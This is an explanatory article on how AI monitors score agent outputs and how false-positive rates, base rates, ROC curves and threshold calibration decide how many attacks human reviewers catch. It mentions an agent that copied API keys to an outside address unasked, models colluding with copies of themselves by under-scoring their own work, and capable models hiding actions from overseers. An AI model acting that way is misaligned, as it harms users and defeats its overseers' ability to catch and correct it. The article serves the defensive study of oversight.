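# How well weaker AI monitors catch stronger models at low false-positive rates

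## From suspicion score to human review

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's outputs and gives each one a suspicion score, with higher numbers for more suspicious outputs. Developers use monitors on AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or an email account. Agents produce far more output than people can read, so the monitor reads all of it and people review the outputs with the highest scores.

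How well this works depends on how many outputs reviewers have time to read. If they can read only one or two in every hundred, a bad output reaches them only when it scores above nearly all the good ones, some of which may also score highly because they look very odd. In many designs, the monitor is also a weaker model than the one whose work it reads (the monitored model), so it may not understand everything it reads.

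### One output, start to finish

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent runs that language models wrote based on real incidents. It describes one incident in which an agent managing the training of a machine-learning model was moving a data pipeline and, without being asked, copied API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another) to an outside address.

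A developer building a monitor for that agent would first have chosen what input the monitor receives, how often it gives a score, and how it arrives at the score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats these as the three parts of any monitor. The input might be only the latest command or the whole run so far. Some monitors also read the agent's written reasoning or its internal activations, according to the survey of methods in *PreAct-Bench* (2026). In the setup of Pramod and colleagues, a language model gives a score from 1 to 10 several times, and the mean is the suspicion score.

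Suppose the monitor gives the step that copies the keys scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, for a mean of 7. The developer has set a threshold, and a person reviews any output that scores at or above it. If the threshold is 6.5, a reviewer opens the run, sees that the keys were copied out and revokes them. The same score would not trigger a review if the threshold were 8.

An output can be a single message, a single action or a whole run. Researchers call the record of a run a trajectory. Here, an attack is any output the monitor should flag, whether or not anyone intended harm. For example, wiping a database counts as an attack even if the agent did it through carelessness. All other outputs are benign. Since the monitor can either flag an output or not, there are four possible outcomes.

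| | The monitor flags it | The monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | True positive: a person sees the attack | False negative: the attack goes through unseen |
| Benign output | False positive: a person reads it for nothing | True negative: nobody spends any time on it |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The catch rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. Other names for it are true-positive rate and recall.
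- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign outputs that the monitor flags.
- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are attacks.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are attacks.

The catch rate and the FPR both depend on the threshold. Lowering it can only raise them or leave them unchanged, and a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from a catch rate without its FPR. For example, one monitor in *StepShield*, which matches each step against 847 fixed text patterns, flagged 86.1% of the bad runs but also 77.8% of the clean ones. On the bad runs, it raised the alarm an average of five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

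Those premature alarms still count towards the catch rate, which usually includes flags anywhere in the run. Pramod and colleagues therefore split the catch rate into early, timely and late flags. The distinction matters most where a flag stops the agent automatically. Where a person reads the whole run afterwards, an early flag still leads them to the attack.

A human reviewer may still miss the attack. Felicia and colleagues had three security engineers read 100 bad runs step by step, and reported a human catch rate of 95%. The calculations below assume that reviewers catch every attack they review, which slightly overstates how many are caught.

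### How review capacity fixes the false-positive rate

A developer might seem free to choose an FPR. In practice the number of reviewers chooses it. Let the agents produce N outputs a day and let the staff have time to read R of them. The audit budget, the share of all outputs that people can afford to review, is then b = R/N. The monitor's flags have to fit inside that budget, and they come from attacks and from benign outputs. With p for the base rate:

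b = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × FPR

Rearranged, this gives the FPR that the budget allows:

FPR = (b − p × catch rate) / (1 − p)

When attacks are rare, p is close to zero, so the terms containing it nearly vanish and the FPR is about R/N, the number of outputs reviewers can check divided by the number produced. For example, if reviewers can check 1,000 of 100,000 daily outputs, R/N is 1%. If 100 of the outputs are attacks and the monitor catches 60 of them, the other 940 reviews go to benign outputs. There are 99,900 benign outputs, so the FPR is 0.94%, close to the 1% estimate.

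Lowering the threshold never makes the monitor miss more attacks, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the number of flags within the budget. Pramod and colleagues frame the problem this way, maximising detection while keeping the FPR at or below a limit α. They set α at 10%, a loose limit that would mean about 10,000 reviews a day for the agents in the example. Early work on the problem used a budget of 2% of trajectories.

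They also explain why they avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and catch rate in one number. Unlike the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, F1 changes with the share of attacks in the test data, and a benchmark for studying misuse contains a far higher share of misuse than real-world use does.

The shortcut fails when attacks are common. If 8.1% of runs are attacks and people can review only 2% of all runs, even a perfect monitor catches at most a quarter of the attacks, because there are about four times as many attacks as reviews. More generally, the catch rate cannot exceed b/p, where b is the fraction of runs people can review and p is the fraction that are attacks.

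A monitor with a "1% FPR" can also create very different amounts of reading, depending on whether the 1% refers to steps or to runs. The monitors in *StepShield* judge each step as it comes, and one flag marks the entire run, so longer runs give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Runs in the benchmark average 12.7 steps. If false alarms were independent across steps, an FPR of 5.6% per run would correspond to about 0.45% per step. This conversion is rough because false alarms probably aren't independent, since a run that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next.

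### When attacks are rare

A developer can use the FPR to estimate how much benign material the reviewers will read. But to know how likely a given flag is to be an attack, the reviewers need the precision, which depends heavily on the base rate of attacks.

The best all-round monitor in *StepShield*, by its authors' account, was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, working from a prompt that lists kinds of violation with examples. On a test set of 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones it flagged 103 of the bad and 6 of the clean, a catch rate of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. Half the runs in that set are attacks, so nearly every flag is right. Felicia and colleagues then asked what would happen at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of bad runs in their larger test collection (639 of 7,935). Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

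precision = (p × catch rate) / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × FPR)

precision = (0.081 × 0.954) / (0.081 × 0.954 + 0.919 × 0.056) ≈ 0.60

Two in five flags are now false alarms, even though the monitor has not changed. The same calculation at lower base rates gives the following results for 10,000 runs.

| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
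| 50% | 5,000 | 4,770 | 280 | 94% |
| 8.1% | 810 | 773 | 515 | 60% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 554 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 559 | 1.7% |

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is about 17 here, whatever the base rate. If the odds start at 1 to 999, a flag raises them to only about 1 to 59.

It is unclear which row is realistic. Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative and compare it with failure rates of 24% or more in other benchmarks. But those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures, so they are a poor guide to how an agent behaves in ordinary work. The 0.1% row is also an assumption, included to show the direction and size of the effect.

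The 60% precision estimate is uncertain because it rests on six flagged runs out of 108. A standard 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the precision between 77% and 42%. The same monitor's results on a second set, with 639 clean runs and 639 bad ones, are a larger concern. Its FPR there was 36.4% and its catch rate was 62%, which would give a precision of about 13% at a base rate of 8.1%.

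Felicia and colleagues attribute the gap to the templates used to produce the second set. They had used the same templates to develop their detection patterns, and they think this made the clean runs artificially hard for the language model and artificially easy for the pattern-matcher. The effect on the pattern-matcher is easy to believe, but it is less clear why the templates would have made the runs harder for a language model. Whatever the cause, a monitor's FPR depends on the benign outputs used to measure it, and it can change more than sixfold when those outputs change.

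The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer handles the alarms. If the detector catches every intrusion, its FPR has to be around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Even at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the same detector would give the officer 100 false alarms a day, and its precision would be about 2%.

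Axelsson's calculation also shows which of the two rates matters more. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a fall in the catch rate from 100% to 70% takes the precision only from 66% to 58%. The *StepShield* results show the same thing with an AI monitor. When Felicia and colleagues put OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GPT-4.1-mini, the catch rate fell to 88%, but it flagged only one of the 108 clean runs. At a base rate of 0.1% its precision would be about 9%, five times as high. (One flagged run is thin evidence for an FPR, so the factor of five is very uncertain.)

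Axelsson thought that low precision would teach the security officer to ignore the alarm, even if there were time to check every one. He drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, and said nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. The worry seems to apply only partly to AI monitoring. The officer had other duties that the alarm interrupted, whereas a developer who sets an audit budget has already decided to pay people to read mostly benign outputs. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who reads 1,000 runs at random will find one attack on average, and one who reads 1,000 flagged runs will find about 17. That may well be worth the cost, provided the reviewer stays attentive while reading nearly 60 false alarms for each attack.

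A high share of benign outputs among those left unflagged is not evidence that a monitor catches attacks. If one output in 1,000 is an attack, that share is 99.9% even if the monitor flags nothing.

The *StepShield* monitor still exceeds a budget of 2%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it flags 5.7% of all runs, nearly three times what the reviewers could read. The developer would have to raise the threshold, and some attacks would then fall below it along with the benign runs. The number of attacks missed this way matters most, but it can't be calculated from a single pair of rates. Felicia and colleagues scored their monitors on yes-or-no flags and left graded scores to later work.

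### Why use a weaker monitor?

There are two reasons to use a weaker model as the monitor, even though using the best model available is the obvious way to catch more attacks.

A monitor that reads every step of every run can easily become a large part of the total cost. In *StepShield*, GPT-4.1-mini cost $0.30 per 1,000 steps, against $15 for Claude Opus 4, a much larger model from Anthropic. Both had a false-positive rate of 5.6% on the 216-run test set, and GPT-4.1-mini caught 95% of the bad runs while Opus 4 caught 93%. With 108 bad runs, that difference is two or three cases, so it does not show that Opus 4 is worse, but it does suggest that paying fifty times as much brought little benefit on these attacks. Both models date from 2025, and language models wrote the attacks to order, so a harder set might well show a difference between them.

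The other reason is trust. Developers worry that a model capable enough to have its own aims might deliberately act against its overseers and hide it. A monitor of similar ability could do the same. Researchers therefore distinguish trusted models from untrusted ones. A trusted model is one that its developer judges unlikely to work against its overseers, often because it is too weak to do so. An untrusted model, usually a stronger one, is one for which the developer cannot make that judgment, though it may be harmless.

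When a trusted monitor oversees an untrusted model, there is a capability gap, meaning that the monitored model is more capable than its monitor on some stated measure, such as a benchmark score. The monitor therefore has to judge work that it might not be able to do. It may miss a subtle flaw in a piece of code, which lets an attack through, or it may give benign code a high score because it cannot follow it, which uses up the audit budget. For cases where the gap is too wide for the trusted monitor to follow the work, the survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes using a separate copy of the untrusted model as the monitor.

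That closes the gap, but the scores themselves may be unreliable. The best-known worry is that a model might collude with another copy of itself by recognising its work and deliberately giving it a low score. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar result without any deliberate collusion. They asked models to write code patches and then rate whether the patches were correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one that presented the patch as coming from elsewhere.

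When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (AUC measures how well scores separate two groups; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.92 when the model gave its rating in the turn after writing the patch, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The AUC fell mostly because broken patches got higher ratings, while the ratings of working patches changed less. In another test, where planted comments had led the model to write insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as its own.

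Telling a model that it was the author had very little effect. The bias depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written it. An easy remedy for this part of the problem is therefore to give the work to a separate instance of the model with no memory of producing it. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers usually test monitors on stored examples from other sources, where the bias is weak or absent, so a self-monitor can look better in testing than it is in use.

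However, two copies of a model are not independent even in separate conversations, and a different model may not be independent enough either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers to exam questions were right, without an answer key. They measured the similarity between a judge and the model it judged by how much the two agreed beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation is legitimate, because an accurate judge resembles an accurate model and should give it high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

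The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. If the same holds for attacks, a strong monitor will tend to overlook what a strong monitored model overlooks. It may not, because marking exam answers is quite different from spotting a stolen key, and a deliberate attack is not a mistake by the attacker.

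The weaker monitor is cheaper, and its performance in use is also easier to predict from tests. A developer can run a trusted monitor on known attacks, count how many it flags at the FPR the budget allows, and expect roughly the same in use, as long as the test attacks and benign outputs resemble the real ones. An untrusted monitor may score outputs differently when it is being tested, so the developer needs further evidence that its test results will hold in use.

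## Why the catch rate depends on the highest benign scores

A monitor that gives graded scores has a catch rate for every false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

### From two sets of scores to a curve

To find a point on the curve, a developer scores a set of benign outputs and a set of attacks. Suppose there are 10,000 benign outputs and 200 attacks, and the reviewers can handle an FPR of 1%. The developer sets the threshold at the hundredth-highest benign score, which is the 99th percentile, so that the monitor flags 100 benign outputs. The developer then counts the attacks that score at or above the threshold. If 120 do, the catch rate at 1% FPR is 60%. Repeating this for every FPR from 0 to 100% gives the whole curve.

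Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, write the procedure as a formula:

catch rate at FPR f = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − f))

Here F₀(x) is the share of benign outputs that score x or less, and F₁(x) is the share of attacks that do. The inner part of the formula finds the threshold from the benign scores, and the outer part gives the share of attacks that score above it.

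The threshold depends only on the highest benign scores. The other 9,900 benign outputs in the example could all score much lower, and the catch rate would still be 60%. If the threshold is 7, getting the monitor to give routine file edits a 1 instead of a 3 will catch no more attacks. Lowering the scores of the hundred or so most suspicious-looking benign outputs would help, as would raising the scores of attacks that score just below the threshold.

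The AUC, by contrast, gives every benign output the same weight. It is the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign output, with ties counting half, so nearly all the comparisons involve routine outputs. FPRs from 0 to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. If every attack scored just below the top 1% of benign outputs, the monitor would catch no attacks at an FPR of 1% but still have an AUC of 0.99, which is "very strong" under Gneiting and Vogel's proposed labels.

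### When both sets of scores are normal

That example is contrived, but there is also a large difference in a simple model of more ordinary cases. In this model, benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same curve shifted up by d′. The monitor's discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

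For the AUC, take one random attack and one random benign output and subtract the benign score from the attack score. The difference is normal with mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The attack scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, which gives the result that *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses to simulate test data:

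AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For the catch rate, the threshold that leaves a share f of benign outputs above it is −Φ⁻¹(f), which is 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and 2.05 for 2%. An attack scores above that threshold with probability

catch rate at FPR f = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(f))

With d′ = 2 and an FPR of 1%, the catch rate is Φ(2 − 2.33) = Φ(−0.33), or 37%. The table adds a column for the looser 10% FPR limit that Pramod and colleagues used.

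| d′ | AUC | Catch rate at 1% FPR | Catch rate at 2% FPR | Catch rate at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 48% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 15% | 39% |

When d′ falls from 3 to 2, the AUC drops by only 0.06, but the catch rate at 1% FPR halves. When d′ falls from 3 to 1, the AUC drops by less than a quarter and the catch rate by seven-eighths. This comparison slightly understates the AUC's decline, because a monitor that scores at random already has an AUC of 0.5. At d′ = 1, the AUC's advantage over random scoring is just over half what it was at d′ = 3 (0.26 versus 0.48), while the catch rate's advantage is about a ninth of what it was (8 percentage points versus 74).

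The reason is that an attack has to outscore 99% of benign outputs before a reviewer sees it. At d′ = 2 the average attack outscores 97.7% of them, which sounds impressive but isn't enough. The catch rate changes fastest when d′ is near 2.33, because the average attack then sits right at the threshold and a small change in scores moves many attacks across it. The AUC is already close to its ceiling at that point. (Below a d′ of about 1.2 the AUC falls faster in absolute terms, but by then the monitor is catching few attacks anyway.)

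The AUC formula can be inverted to d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), which lets a reader estimate a catch rate from a published AUC. Khullar and colleagues found that AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.89 for self-rated code patches. Under the normal model, that fall would cut the share of broken patches caught at 1% FPR from 83% to 28%. These figures are rough because a model's ratings may not follow a normal distribution, but they suggest that a loss of 0.10 in AUC can be serious.

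### One AUC, several catch rates

The conversion also assumes that attack scores vary as much as benign scores. If they don't, the AUC no longer determines the catch rate, even when both sets of scores are normal. Keep the benign scores at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the attack scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The same two arguments then give

AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

catch rate at FPR f = Φ((μ + Φ⁻¹(f))/σ)

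*A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (2024) gives the curve in the equivalent form Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(f)), with a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ. The next table compares three sets of attacks with the same AUC.

| Attack scores | AUC | Catch rate at 1% FPR | Catch rate at 2% FPR | Catch rate at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.58, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.92 | 7% | 17% | 72% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.92 | 37% | 48% | 76% |
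| Mean 3.16, standard deviation 2 | 0.92 | 66% | 71% | 83% |

In the top row, nearly all the attacks look mildly odd and hardly any look alarming. In the bottom row, the attacks vary widely. Many are glaring, and a few look more innocent than the average benign output. A developer who could review only 1% of benign outputs would catch nearly ten times as many attacks in the bottom row as in the top row. At an FPR of 10%, most of this difference is gone, and above about 15%, the developer would catch more attacks in the top row. Comparing the two cases at a loose threshold is therefore a poor way to learn how they compare at a strict one.

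Under the normal model, unequal spreads also mean that a higher score is sometimes weaker evidence of an attack. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of an attack only if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Under the normal model, the curve is concave only when the spreads are equal. In the top row of the table, the evidence for an attack is strongest at a score of about 2.1 and weakens above that, because the very highest scores belong mostly to benign outputs. Reviewers who read every output scoring above 2.33 would read 1% of benign outputs and catch 7% of these attacks. If they instead read only the outputs scoring between 1.99 and 2.22, they would still read 1% of benign outputs but catch about 10% of the attacks.

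Building a review process around such a band would be risky, because choosing the band requires knowing what the attacks look like. But the band shows that reading the highest-scoring items first is the best policy only if the monitor's ranking is reliable at the top.

### Reporting the strict end of the curve

Privacy researchers met the same problem in membership inference, the task of working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple method that guesses "member" when the model's error on an example is low. The method was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But it identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

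Its accuracy came from the other end of the scale, where it correctly identified all of the 1% of examples with the highest error as non-members. A monitor with the same flaw would be good at clearing benign outputs but useless at picking out attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, where low FPRs take up as much room as high ones.

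Part of their reasoning does not carry over to monitoring. They compare two methods: one identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to privacy. A monitor that was certain about 0.1% of attacks would be nearly worthless, because the rest would go through. Monitoring needs a low FPR because people can read only a limited number of flagged cases, so the most useful FPR to report is the one the audit budget allows, even if a lower one can be measured.

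The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve over a chosen range of FPRs, usually from 0 up to a limit u. It is a compromise between measuring the whole curve and measuring a single point on it. *ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020) describes u as the largest acceptable FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, uses the partial AUC and the catch rate at low FPR as main measures and gives the ordinary AUC only for reference.

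The raw area is hard to interpret because a perfect monitor scores only u. Dividing the area by u gives the average catch rate over the range. It follows from the definition in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* that this average is also the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign output from the highest-scoring fraction u of benign outputs. In effect, it is an AUC that leaves out the lower-scoring benign outputs.

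Some software uses a different scale, due to the statistician Donna McClish, which puts chance at 0.5 and perfection at 1 whatever the range:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (partial AUC − u²/2) / (u − u²/2))

The term u²/2 is the area a random monitor would get. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, give a medical example in which a neurological scale predicted which patients would do badly after a brain haemorrhage. For FPRs from 0 to 10%, the scale's partial AUC was 0.031 out of a possible 0.10, which is an average catch rate of 31%, or 0.637 on McClish's scale.

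For a monitor with d′ = 2 and a false-positive range of 0 to 2%, the three versions are 0.0069, 0.35 and 0.67. A reader who mistook 0.67 for the average catch rate would overestimate that rate by nearly a factor of two, so a report should state both the range and the scaling.

The choice of range can decide which detector looks better. Robin and colleagues compared the neurological scale with a blood marker. For FPRs up to 10%, their partial areas were almost equal, at 0.031 and 0.030. Over the part of the curve where the catch rate is above 90%, the neurological scale was clearly better, with an area of 0.043 against 0.014. For an audit, the natural upper limit is the FPR that the budget allows. If the budget allows 1%, nine-tenths of a 0 to 10% range covers thresholds that reviewers could not use.

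A single catch rate at a fixed FPR is easier to act on than a partial AUC. It corresponds to a specific threshold, and the developer can multiply the catch rate by the expected number of attacks to estimate how many the reviewers will see. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that fixing the FPR of a medical test produces one decision rule, which a partial AUC does not. The partial AUC also averages in thresholds stricter than the developer needs. With d′ = 2, the average catch rate over FPRs from 0 to 2% is 35%, although the monitor would catch 48% of attacks at the 2% limit.

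On the other hand, the catch rate at a single FPR depends on the few benign test outputs that happen to score near the threshold, so an average over a range of FPRs is usually steadier. The two measures can also lead to different conclusions. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes McClish's comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's history. The difference was significant at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

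Carrington and colleagues object that the partial AUC uses negatives (here, benign outputs) only to set the limits of the FPR range. That seems a minor drawback when the number of reviewers already determines the FPR. A developer who knows the review budget should probably report the catch rate at the FPR it allows first, and add the partial AUC if the budget may change or two monitors' ROC curves cross.

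### Legitimate outputs that look like attacks

The benign outputs that score in the top 1% are often of a few recognisable kinds. A security team's agent may copy keys or scan a network as part of its job. Another agent may discuss a harm at length while refusing a harmful request. Machine-learning researchers call benign cases that resemble the target "hard negatives", and a small class of them can use up the whole audit budget.

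Suppose that 98% of benign outputs are ordinary, with scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attack scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. If all benign outputs were ordinary, the monitor would have an AUC of 0.98 and would catch 75% of attacks at 1% FPR. But the other 2% come from the security team's agents, and their scores have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A random output from these agents scores higher than a random attack 92% of the time.

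| FPR | Catch rate without the hard cases | Catch rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 2% |
| 2% | 83% | 42% |
| 3% | 87% | 75% |

At an FPR of 1%, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 5, the middle of the security team's scores, and almost every review goes to that team's work. The monitor still tells attacks from ordinary outputs as well as before, and its AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.965. To restore a 75% catch rate, the developer would have to review 3% of benign outputs, because the security team's work makes up the highest-scoring 2%.

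In the extreme case, a share h of benign outputs scores higher than every attack. The monitor then catches nothing until the FPR exceeds h. Above that, its catch rate at an FPR of f equals its catch rate at an FPR of (f − h)/(1 − h) with those outputs removed. The AUC falls only to 1 − h times its value without them.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the effect on simulated agent runs. It tested detectors meant to catch agents that had followed instructions planted by an outsider, for example in an email. One detector, a simple statistical classifier, used the tools the agent had called and features such as the length of the run, and had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in its training data, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard benign runs.

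With attacks making up 2% of runs, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if none of the benign runs were hard cases and 3.9% if all of them were. Hard cases make up 1,500 of the benchmark's 5,500 benign runs, and at the false-positive rates implied by those precisions, they would cause over half of the false alarms. The threshold is far looser than an audit budget of 1 or 2% would allow. At a stricter threshold, hard cases would probably make up an even larger share of the flags.

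Benign outputs sometimes score high only because they are unfamiliar. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combined safety classifiers with detectors that look for text unlike the training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe chats, the best combination raised the average catch rate on unforeseen kinds of bad behaviour from 39% to 45%. But one detector, also set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, flagged 98.4% of harmless chats machine-translated into Swahili. If 1% of a service's traffic were in Swahili, that detector's overall false-positive rate would nearly double.

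Adding 20 Swahili samples lowered the rate to 7.6%, so a few samples can be enough once a developer knows which class is causing the problem. Finding that class is harder, because developers can't identify it from a test set of ordinary chats.

Medical statisticians handle known groups in a related way. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio describe setting a separate threshold for each group, such as each age band, so that every group has the same FPR. In the example above, a separate threshold for the security team's agents would bring the catch rate among everyone else's outputs back to 75% at 1% FPR. But the security team's threshold would be very high, at about 7.3, so the monitor would miss an attack by one of the team's agents unless it looked far more suspicious than the team's normal work. The method also needs reliable group labels that the monitored model cannot choose for itself.

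### Where the normal model fails

The security team's outputs also show how badly a normal curve can fit the highest benign scores. The mixture of ordinary and hard cases has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.22. A single normal curve fitted to it would give an AUC of 0.967, close to the true 0.965, but a catch rate of 52% at 1% FPR, when the true rate is 2%.

A mixture of easy and hard attacks can cause the opposite error, making the equal-variance model underestimate the catch rate. If half the attacks are blatant, with scores around 4, and the monitor can't tell the other half from benign outputs, the AUC is 0.75. That is about the same as for d′ = 1 in the equal-variance model, where the catch rate at 1% FPR is 9%. With this mixture, the catch rate is 48% at 1% FPR and only 55% at 10% FPR, so a developer who hired ten times as many reviewers would catch few additional attacks.

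A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves it unchanged. Robin and colleagues explain that the normal model requires only that some rescaling of this kind would make both sets of scores normal, and skewed scores can still meet this condition. But a threshold calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores can be wrong if those scores are skewed. If benign scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, most are low and a long tail runs upwards. The normal formula puts their 99th percentile at 3.33, but it is actually 4.61. A threshold of 3.33 would flag 3.6% of benign outputs instead of the intended 1%.

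*Impact of methodological assumptions and covariates on the cutoff estimation* (2024) describes several other models for skewed scores. With enough benign outputs, a developer can read the threshold directly from the sorted scores instead of choosing a model.

Gneiting and Vogel tested how well the model fits real scores on four data sets from medicine and weather forecasting, allowing unequal spreads. The evidence against the model was clear for a classifier of HIV samples and weaker for rainfall forecasts. The other two sets had fewer than 120 cases each, probably too few to reveal a poor fit. Even for the HIV classifier, the fitted curve was typically within about two percentage points of the real one. But that figure is an average over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so it is weak evidence of how well the curve fits at FPRs below 1%.

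If the normal model holds, the ROC curve becomes a straight line when both axes are plotted as Φ⁻¹ of the rate, as *Prudence When Assuming Normality* (2019) explains. A bend at the low-FPR end suggests that a catch rate calculated from the AUC will be wrong there.

The normal model does not apply when scores tie, because a normal distribution does not produce ties. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), one method's false-positive rate could not go below about 33% because roughly 3,500 non-members shared the top score.

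## Setting and checking a one per cent threshold

A developer can only estimate the score that 1% of benign outputs exceed, and a small sample contains very few outputs near that score.

### From a benign sample to a threshold

Calibration means choosing a threshold from data. The developer collects benign outputs like those the monitor will read in deployment and scores them with the model version, prompt and number of samples per score that the monitor will use. The developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, then checks it by scoring a fresh set of benign outputs and counting the flags.

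The benign outputs can come from harmless test tasks or from real traffic. Real traffic is more representative, but it may contain unnoticed attacks. These tend to score high and push the threshold up, so the true FPR ends up below the target. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that a standard threshold rule becomes too cautious about false positives when some labels are wrong, and gives a corrected rule that never picks a higher threshold than the standard one.

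This error does little harm when the developer is setting an audit budget, because flagging the top 1% of all traffic uses exactly a 1% budget, however many of the flagged outputs are attacks. It matters more when the developer wants to report a false-positive rate.

### How far off a small sample can be

With 300 benign outputs, a 1% threshold depends on only the three highest scores, and checking it on 300 fresh benign outputs is just as fragile. If the monitor flags 3 of them, the measured FPR is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the agents produce 100,000 outputs a day, reviewers with time for 1,000 could receive anywhere from about 200 to 2,900 benign outputs a day.

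If the monitor flags 10 of 1,000 fresh outputs, the interval narrows to 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many outputs.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated picking the lowest threshold that meets the FPR limit on a sample. Their benign and attack scores followed the equal-variance normal model with d′ = 2, and they aimed for an FPR of at most 5%. They drew 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 benign scores, and used each to choose a threshold. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the sample, did no better.

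That failure rate is to be expected. The method targets the limit exactly, so sampling error puts the true rate above it about as often as below.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A developer can aim lower on purpose. The simplest way is to set the threshold just above the highest score among n benign outputs, so that the monitor flags none of them. Let q be the score that exactly 1% of all benign outputs exceed. If even one of the n scores is above q, the threshold is above q too, and the true FPR is below 1%. The threshold can fail only if all n scores are at or below q. Each score has a 0.99 chance of that, so for independent outputs

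chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% ≤ 0.99ⁿ

With n = 299 this is just under 5%, so 299 benign outputs are enough for 95% confidence. The argument holds for any shape of score distribution.

Tong and colleagues give the general rule. Their subject is Neyman–Pearson classification, the statistical name for maximising the catch rate under an FPR limit α. If m of the n benign scores are above the threshold, then

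chance that the true FPR exceeds α ≤ Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

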